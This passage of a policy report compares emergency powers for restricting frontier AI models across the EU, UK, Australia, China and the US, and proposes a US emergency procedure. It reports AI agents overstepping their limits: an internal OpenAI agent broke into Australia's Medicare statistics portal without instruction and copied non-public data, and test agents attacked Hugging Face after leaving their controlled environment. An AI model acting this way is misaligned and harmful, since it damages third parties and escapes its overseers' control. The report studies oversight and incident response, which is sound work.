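5. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or fails to carry out a measure.

The EU can enforce these requests with fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the highest fine in the three American state laws on incident reporting is $3 million.

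The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product safety law. They suit a model sold through an API but not one with published weights, which no provider can recall.

Article 94 gives providers several protections from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which was written for ordinary goods. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure, tell the provider how to appeal, and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A provider can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime.

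The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider commits to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter (ai-act-law.eu). Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June were a similar bargain, but in the EU the Commission would have had to put it into a formal decision.

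### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission began with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date is probably when the Commission announced them, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

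According to Mondaq, there were two sets of questions. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on sale. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and was mainly about copyright. Other reports combine the two. For example, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes more than thirty replies about safety and security, some of them from Chinese companies. If Mondaq is right, far fewer companies than that may have had to answer questions about dangerous behaviour.

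The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) notes that it had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The statement was a warning rather than a decision, and a month later the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law.

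The Commission also lacks some of the equipment it would need to assess a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Until they are ready, it will depend more on outside experts and on the companies' own test results. By contrast, the American government in June had a laboratory that had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards.

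The act's exemption for testing unreleased models also leaves some doubt about which of the summer's incidents it covers. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48, but they would be hard to apply to an attack by a purely internal model. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Whether any European route is fast enough

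The ordinary route is much too slow for an emergency. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, but if Mätzler's date is right, the Commission was still on the second of the five steps 48 days after the first requests.

But the Commission doesn't have to take every step. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, only measures to reduce a risk require an earlier evaluation. The Commission may request a restriction, withdrawal or recall "where necessary and appropriate", and the structured dialogue is optional. Combined with the exception for urgent cases, this seems to let the Commission request a withdrawal before hearing the company's objections.

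A provider would argue that withdrawing a model can't require less evidence than repairing it. This is a good argument because EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, but no court has ruled on it. A cautious Commission would probably want at least a few days of testing before seeking a withdrawal, and it has no quick remedy if a provider refuses. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply, which could take months. Most large developers would probably comply long before then because they want to keep selling in Europe.

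Italy's data protection authority has already acted faster. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing a leak of users' data and the lack of age checks, among other things. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. On 11 April the authority listed what the company had to do by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

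The Italian block lasted longer than the June order, but OpenAI had a public list of conditions within two weeks. It could also comply with the block fairly easily, because a provider can block most users in one country by their internet address. However, a privacy regulator can act only on privacy problems, and a jailbreak that helps someone write attack code may not involve any personal data.

These powers let European officials stop the supply of a model, but would not have let them restore the EU cybersecurity agency's access to Mythos when the US government's order cut it off.

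### Emergency powers in the UK

Britain has no dedicated law on frontier models. The Labour government promised in 2024 to impose requirements on the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it put off the bill. In 2025 it said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them. A minister who wanted to stop access to a model within hours would need a power that was not written specifically for frontier models.

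The broadest candidate is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which the government can make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. Normally the monarch makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do it alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The act sets three tests:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. This means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to welfare includes deaths, damage to property, and disruption of money, energy, communications or health services.
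- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some effect of the emergency.
- The need for them is urgent.

The regulations must also be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. An agent shutting down hospital computers would probably meet the tests. The fault in Fable 5 would probably have met them only if a laboratory result had shown that serious damage was close.

Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations last no more than thirty days. If ministers had made regulations on Friday 12 June 2026 and laid them before Parliament on Monday 15 June, both Houses would have had to approve them by 21 June, and they would have expired at the end of 11 July. Ministers could then have made new ones, but only by meeting the same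 tests again.

The act is a last resort. Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new statute. They might have trouble enforcing the act against a developer whose staff and servers are in California, but they could order cloud resellers and internet providers in Britain to block the model. They could enforce it more directly against Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London.

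The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and block deals that could threaten national security, including licensing deals as well as company takeovers. In July 2022, ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. They could also use it to stop a British developer from handing a model's weights to a foreign buyer. A full review can take months, but ministers can freeze the deal in the meantime with an interim order.

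This power is much less useful against a jailbreak, because someone who jailbreaks a model normally acquires only answers. The act defines control of an asset broadly enough that a lawyer might argue that a subscription to a model counts as a deal. That reading would stretch an investment law much as Commerce stretched export law in June.

The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is Britain's best technical resource, but it has no power to issue orders. It tests models that companies let it see and advises ministers. It had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so British officials had a source of independent advice about the model. The most likely first step in a real emergency is therefore a call from the institute to the developer. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the government could turn to the 2004 act.

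### The Medicare portal in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Canberra time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and copied both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost a hundred pages of official emails and text messages.

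OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or passwords. But the agent had run commands on the server, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. An attacker with the same access might have done more.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack and covered billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in a message about a "security vulnerability" sent at 2:42 a.m. to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives tips from the public. The agency's security staff did not find the message until the next afternoon, in a routine check. They started to verify it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

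The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) had reported it by the 24th.

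| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's records showed the breach, but its staff had apparently not found it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The email was on its way from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

A mandatory deadline would have shortened only the second period. With a 72-hour rule like New York's, senior officials would have heard about the breach after 66 days instead of 92, if nothing else had changed. The longest delay occurred because OpenAI did not watch its own agents closely. Services Australia did not detect the intrusion either. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by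 Australian inquiry*.

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology. He said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI's staff had used a technical inbox to reach their technical counterparts because they saw the breach as a technical matter.

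That explanation is believable, and it shows a weakness that a deadline would not fix. OpenAI's email accurately described what the agent had done, but it was written like the routine bug reports that software companies and researchers send to agencies all the time. A minister needed to know that an AI agent had broken into a government server without being instructed to, and neither OpenAI nor the agency had a procedure for getting that information to one.

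The committee also heard that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than a hundred organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Each company was reporting on its own records, so outsiders could not check either answer.

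### What changed in Australia afterwards

OpenAI changed its practice first. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. When another agent got into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, though one case is not much evidence.

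The federal government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and began checking its own computer systems and examining whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and the incident has strengthened its case for one.

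Until then, its strongest emergency powers come from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. If a cyberattack on critical infrastructure poses a material risk to the country's stability, defence or national security, a minister can authorise directions to the organisation affected. As a last resort, the government's cyber specialists can work on its systems themselves. These directions go mainly to the owners and operators of the systems under attack, and OpenAI was neither. A breach of non-sensitive health statistics would also have been very unlikely to meet the threshold.

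### Incident rules in China

China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in Europe or the American states. Under national measures in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours, and most other network operators have four. Under the measures' classification guide, an incident is relatively serious if, for example, it leaks the data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

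China's measures, like Australia's critical infrastructure law, require the organisation whose network has the problem to report it. The American state laws and the EU's AI Act put that duty on the model's developer. Under a rule like China's, the US government could have heard about the July attack from Hugging Face within hours, though it would not have learned whose agents were responsible.

Chinese officials can restrict a model under the interim measures on generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023. A provider whose model produces illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can suspend the service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one. They can also have technical measures taken against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which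 in practice can mean blocking it.

The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model's escape during an internal test would fall mainly under cybersecurity law. If a company publishes its model's weights, as many leading Chinese developers do, suspending its chatbot would leave copies of the model in use elsewhere.

China also has a general Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, which sorts most emergencies into four levels and gives governments broad powers over people and property. The national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security among the risks to prepare for. That year, China's cybersecurity standards committee published advice for generative AI providers on grading and responding to incidents.

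These texts contain little about the decision to restrict a frontier model. They do not set a level of cyber capability at which officials would act, name a laboratory that must test the model first, or describe how a suspended provider can resume service. Chinese authorities also publish few details of how they handle individual companies. Officials have ample power to stop a domestic service quickly, but outsiders cannot tell what would lead them to use it.

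On paper, a Chinese company can answer the allegations before officials punish it, and can ask for an administrative review or sue afterwards. Officials can usually enforce the punishment during the review or lawsuit. The courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of overturning a decision that senior leaders support.

### The US–China incident channel

An AI agent from the US or China could attack systems in the other country, and officials there might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the rival state. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the text. They are nearly identical, but the White House wrote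 "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

The agreement followed a first round of AI talks that month, held as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China.

By mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. Bessent had said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked a more basic question, whether an "incident"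 meant a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash. Officials who received a warning would need to call different people in each case.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November to work out further details.

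The comparison with the nuclear hotline is only partly apt. American and Soviet leaders controlled the weapons they were calling about, and generally knew when they had launched one. AI agents are run by private companies, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare portal. If that portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have used a hotline to warn Beijing in June or July. A hotline might still have helped if Beijing had detected the intrusion first and wanted to ask whether it was deliberate. American officials could then have asked the developers to search their records.

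### Comparison with the United States

The table lists the strongest power that officials in each jurisdiction could plausibly use at short notice. The speeds are rough estimates for cases where the evidence is ready.

| | Power | Speed | Stated threshold | Rights of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Is informed" letter | Hours | Unacceptable risk of diversion to a listed use or user | No hearing first; limited court review |
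| EU | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Days, if the urgent route works | "Necessary and appropriate" | Reasons, ten working days to reply or a prompt hearing afterwards, and court review |
| UK | Emergency regulations | Hours to days | Serious threat to welfare, the environment or security; necessity; urgency | No guaranteed hearing; votes in Parliament and court review |
| China | Suspension of a service | Probably hours to days | A serious breach, or refusal to correct one | A chance to respond and appeal on paper; little independent review |
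| Australia | Directions after a serious cyberattack | Hours to days | Material risk to stability, defence or national security | Usually consultation first; the directions would seldom reach the developer |

No government in the table has published a measurable level of danger at which it would restrict a model. The EU's "necessary and appropriate" is hardly more precise than the American "unacceptable risk". The British test is the most specific, because it lists the kinds of harm that count, but ministers would still have to judge what was serious. The governments differ more clearly in what happens after they restrict a model. A company in the EU would be entitled to the Commission's exact reasons, whereas Anthropic says it was not given exact reasons in June. British regulations expire on a known date unless ministers justify new ones, while Lutnick's letter applied until further notice.

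The EU, British and Chinese powers would mostly restrict a model by location, as Italy did with ChatGPT. A provider can comply with such an order within hours and keep serving users elsewhere. Anthropic could not do that in June because Commerce restricted Fable 5 by nationality.

But a government can do little about an agent running outside its territory. Australia could have closed the Medicare portal on 19 June if anyone there had noticed the intrusion. To stop the agent, it would have needed help from OpenAI, or from US officials who could reach the company.

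## What a standing emergency procedure would contain

Aviation, medical and banking regulators can stop a company's business overnight, and the law sets out beforehand who acts and what recourse the company has. Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would create a similar arrangement for frontier models. Each bill has provisions that the other lacks, and probably neither would have covered the June jailbreak or the July attack on Hugging Face.

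### Grounding an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order without notice when it believes safety requires immediate action. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people, less than five months after a crash of the same model in Indonesia killed 189. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA said at first that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, when satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage linked the two flights.

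The FAA's order let planes already in the air finish their flights, and allowed flights without passengers for storage, repair and testing. But it had no end date, and the grounding lasted twenty months. The agency did not publish its proposed repairs for comment until August 2020.

The FAA handled a later case better. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the agency grounded 171 aircraft. Eighteen days later it approved an inspection method, and airlines could return each plane to service as soon as it passed. The June order against Anthropic also lasted eighteen days, but the company spent much of that time finding out what it had to do.

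When the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate by emergency order, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

AI differs from aviation in how much officials can safely disclose. The FAA can publish a fault in an aircraft without making the aircraft more dangerous, but if officials describe a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, attackers learn where to look.

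### Recalling a drug or a device

The Food and Drug Administration usually starts by asking a company to recall its product, and most recalls are voluntary. The agency grades each recall by danger, from Class I (a reasonable chance of serious harm or death) to Class III (harm is unlikely).

If the maker of a dangerous medical device refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution immediately and tell hospitals to stop using the device. The agency must offer the maker a hearing within ten days and can order a recall only after that. The law also forbids recalling a device from hospitals if removing it would endanger patients more than leaving it in use. An AI procedure needs the same comparison, because the June order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to repair software.

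The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once over an "imminent hazard" and may not delegate that decision. Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 to suspend approval of the diabetes drug phenformin, and gave doctors about three months to move patients to other treatments.

Medical regulators mostly look for harm that appears across many patients, and doctors have good reason to report it. But someone who finds a useful jailbreak will keep quiet about it, and may be able to do serious damage alone. AI officials will therefore have to rely more on tests and less on reports of harm than medical regulators do.

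### Closing a bank over a weekend

When an American bank is failing, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) secretly invites other banks to bid for it. Supervisors typically close the bank on a Friday evening, and its branches reopen under the buyer's name by Monday, so depositors may notice little beyond the change of name.

Silicon Valley Bank failed too fast for regulators to have a buyer ready when California's regulator closed it on the morning of Friday 10 March 2023. On Sunday the government invoked an exception that let it protect every depositor, including those above the insurance limit. That exception requires approval from two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president. All of them agreed within a weekend, so a procedure can require several approvals without causing weeks of delay.

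Large banks must write "living wills" that explain how to wind them up. An AI developer could write a much shorter one that names the older model that would take over each function. A substitute model is the nearest equivalent to a buyer for a failed bank, because no rival can take over Fable 5 in a weekend. Anthropic would have to give that rival the weights.

### Proposals from researchers and from Anthropic

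Researchers had described both the problem and some of the tools before 2026. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out measures a developer could take after releasing a dangerous model, from limits on particular users or features to a full shutdown. They recommended that developers warn customers in advance that they might take such measures. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model that escapes control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. What officials feared in June was close to the third emergency, but with digital weapons instead of biological ones.

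Two days before Commerce's letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modelled on the FAA that could block or reverse a model's release. Outside evaluators would first have to assess the model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The FAA approach has a weakness, because the agency certified the 737 MAX before its two crashes and left much of the checking to Boeing.

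In a more detailed framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers several limits to choose from:

- The agency could act only by suing the developer. In an imminent catastrophe it might impose a provisional measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- It could not rely on its own view of the risk. It would need a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger.
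- It would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and a developer could get a fast court review.

The second limit protects companies against a hostile official, but it fits the June case badly. Amazon, which was not Fable 5's evaluator, found the fault within two days of the release. Under a strict version of the limit, officials would have had to wait for an evaluator to confirm the finding. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits because it would be subject to the rules, but they are still sensible responses to what happened to it two days later.

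Rozenshtein argued after the letter that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process", but he did not draft them. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and a clear leadership structure, and says Congress could also create an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. It gives lobbying as one reason, citing reports that David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, helped persuade the president to delay the June executive order until officials shortened the review period.

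### The two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) sponsor the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The table draws on the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) and the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
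|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security, through CISA, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Notice | Notice and a chance to repair, unless the danger is too close | None required before the order |
| Measures | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Any proportionate step, from suspending one account to a shutdown |
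| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None |
| First review | A fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order | A petition to the same department within 48 hours |
| Ending | The order must state conditions, and the secretary must lift it once they are met | No stated conditions |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act has much stronger provisions on how a restriction ends. According to its summary, federal officials may also restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. That clause might not have stopped Lutnick, who in June instead cited the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence.

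The 45-day limit on a provisional order is also generous. It is two and a half times as long as the June order lasted, so Commerce would never have had to make the written finding that a final order requires.

The Kill Switch Act is better on the mechanics. A company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, and CISA must then check. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of continuity for businesses. The bill partly addresses this by requiring CISA to consider making developers able to move operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

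The bill's review process is weaker than its deadlines suggest. The deadlines of 48 hours and five days match those in aviation, but the petition goes to the same department that issued the order, and it fails if the department doesn't answer in time. The developer also has sixty days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Neither bill fits the summer's events well. Amazon's technique had caused no incident, so the Kill Switch Act would not have applied. The act also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A literal reading could exclude a model released three days earlier, although CISA could correct the definition by rule. The FRONTIER Act sets about the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the state laws, and it would have required Commerce to show a catastrophic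 risk from help that was not otherwise publicly available. Anthropic could have answered that directly with its comparison with weaker models.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. CISA could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but Commerce would still have had to show a catastrophic risk.

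Other proposals are broader or less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would turn recent state laws into federal law, then bar the states from acting, and strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new department had staff and rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would apply to the whole industry and would not give officials a procedure for handling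 one faulty model.

Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the president can veto what they pass, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

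### Choosing among the options

The procedure would specify who may trigger it. One official can act faster than several but is easier to lobby or mislead. A reasonable compromise is to let one technical official order mild, short measures, and to require two signatures for anything that cuts off users. The head of the testing centre would sign to confirm what the model can do, and the Commerce secretary would sign to approve the action.

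The procedure should require stronger evidence for more severe measures. Officials who must wait for harm, as under the Kill Switch Act, may respond too late to a jailbreak, but if they need only suspicion, they can withdraw almost any model. Matching the evidence to the measure would let them limit one feature first and go further within days if the tests justify it.

**Notice.** The developer should receive a one-page statement of reasons and the unclassified evidence no later than the order itself. A developer that learns of a fault beforehand may hide its records, so the notice should require it to keep them. The government has little other reason to withhold notice, because the developer is usually the only one who can repair the model.

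**Exemptions.** Vetted defenders and government agencies should keep access unless the evidence concerns them specifically. The drawback is that an attacker who steals one of their accounts keeps access too. Officials should also publish the criteria for exemption in advance and accept small hospitals and foreign partners who meet them. Otherwise they will be choosing which customers get access in the middle of an emergency, as they did on 26 June.

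An emergency order would expire after a short period, so that officials have to look at the evidence again before renewing it. If the period is too short, they will renew orders without reading them, or an attacker will wait for the order to expire. A week is long enough for a laboratory to test a jailbreak and a first repair.

**Publication.** Customers need to know on the first day what is restricted, roughly why, and when officials will next decide on the restriction. Details of the technique that led to the restriction can wait until the developer has blocked it.

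**Conditions for ending.** The order should describe a test that the model can pass, which rules out requiring that nobody can bypass the safeguards. A more realistic test is that the laboratory, in two days of trying, cannot reproduce the fault or get the same help through obvious variations.

The table puts these choices into one explicit version, which assumes that Congress has passed a statute covering Americans as well as foreigners.

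| Measure | Evidence needed | Who signs | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request to repair | A report with prompts and outputs | Duty officer at the testing centre | No legal force |
| 2. Feature limit: an older model answers one kind of request | The laboratory reproduces the fault | Head of the testing centre | 72 hours |
| 3. User limit: vetted users only | The model gives dangerous help that no public rival gives, or an attack is under way | Head of the centre and Commerce secretary | 7 days |
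| 4. Full suspension | As for a user limit, plus evidence that vetted access is dangerous too | The same two | 7 days |

Officials can renew a measure only on the basis of a new test. The firm has 48 hours to petition an independent panel of a judge and two technical experts. The panel must answer within five days, or the order lapses.

### Objections to having a procedure

Some people think existing powers are enough, and the events of June are decent evidence for that view. The models were off within five hours of Commerce sending a letter, and eighteen days later the government had obtained a stronger filter and several promises, all without a new law. But the order stopped Americans from using the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners.

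Others value flexibility more than rules, and the 737 MAX case partly supports them. China and Europe grounded the plane on suspicion, while the FAA waited two more days for data. No third aircraft crashed in that time, but if one had, a strict standard of evidence would have looked terrible. This is a good reason to let officials impose mild measures on weak evidence, but the procedure should still specify whom to call and when each order ends.

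The last objection is that strict rules entrench large firms. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of this. In Just Security's account of the June dispute, the policy analyst Adam Thierer criticised Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls and the administration for issuing an order that centralised control over advanced computing.

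The objection is strong against a licence that every developer needs before release, but weaker against an emergency procedure, under which a small company needs no permission and may never hear from the government. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its most expensive duty, continuous outside assessment, for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Limits on who can use a model are a bigger worry, because large companies are much more likely to be on a list of vetted users.

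### The June case under this procedure

The replay assumes that Andy Jassy calls Scott Bessent at 5 p.m. on Thursday, because the actual hour is not public. It also assumes that Amazon hands over its prompts that evening, and that the laboratory needs one night to reproduce the bypass and 48 hours more to try it on harder tasks.

| Washington time | What happened | Under the procedure |
|---|---|---|
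| Thursday 11 June, 5 p.m. | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass | Bessent passes the report to the duty officer, who calls Amazon and Anthropic |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Senior officials discuss what to do | The laboratory has reproduced the bypass and starts on harder tasks |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Anthropic gets ninety minutes to take down both models | Anthropic gets the evidence in writing, and a request to send code-repair tasks to Opus 4.8 |
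| Friday, 6 p.m. | Anthropic has had Commerce's letter for 39 minutes | If Anthropic has refused, the head of the centre orders the feature limit |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | Both models are off worldwide | Both models are on, and Opus 4.8 answers code-repair requests |
| Sunday 14 June, 9 a.m. | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington that day | The laboratory reports on the harder tasks |

If Sunday's result shows that the technique fails on tasks only a Mythos-class model can do, as Anthropic's account implies, the feature limit ends by 6 p.m. on Monday. Fable 5's users then lose one function for three days instead of the whole model for eighteen days. Anthropic can still build its new filter, but at its own pace.

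If the technique works on those tasks, the two officials sign a user limit at noon on Sunday. It expires on 21 June, but they renew it that day and again on 28 June because Anthropic's repair was not ready until the end of the month. The public gets Fable 5 back around 1 July, after 17 days. Ordinary customers are hardly better off than they were in reality, although they know the reason for the limit and the date of the next decision.

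Several outcomes improve in both cases. Mythos 5 stays on, so American institutions avoid a fourteen-day loss of access, and the NSA and vetted foreign partners keep theirs. Anthropic's foreign engineers can work on the repair. There is also a written record of what officials asked Dario Amodei to do.

If officials were right about the danger, this procedure would leave the models exposed for longer than the June shutdown did. In June, on the assumed timing, the models were shut off about 29 hours after Jassy's call. Under this procedure, the reported technique is blocked after 25 hours, but a wider weakness stays open until Sunday noon, 67 hours after the call. An intelligence service that already knew how to exploit that weakness would have about 38 more hours to do so. Officials could shorten that time by going straight to a user limit, but only with evidence of an attack under way.

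The feature limit is the weakest part of the replay, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company could have moved a whole category of work to Opus 4.8 in one afternoon. If it couldn't, it might have had to take Fable 5 down for the weekend.

Under this procedure, the new filter would still block harmless debugging. The suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos would still rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot see, though it would now support limiting only the suspected accounts. A secretary who preferred an export-control letter could still send one, unless the statute prohibited this regardless of the reason he gave.

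### An agent attacking outside systems

The same timetable would be too slow for an agent that is breaking into a company's servers. The OpenAI agents in the July attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spread evenly over three days, that is almost a thousand during a one-hour meeting.

The order of work therefore has to be reversed, with the pause first and the evidence afterwards. Pausing a test harms hardly anyone outside the developer, which makes false alarms cheap. One version would run like this:

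- **Minute 0.** The victim calls a line that somebody answers at all hours.
- **Minute 10.** The duty officer sends the attacker's network addresses and the times of the intrusion to every large developer's emergency contact.
- **Minute 40.** Each developer either confirms that the agents are not its own or cuts its test agents' internet access. One that isn't sure must cut.
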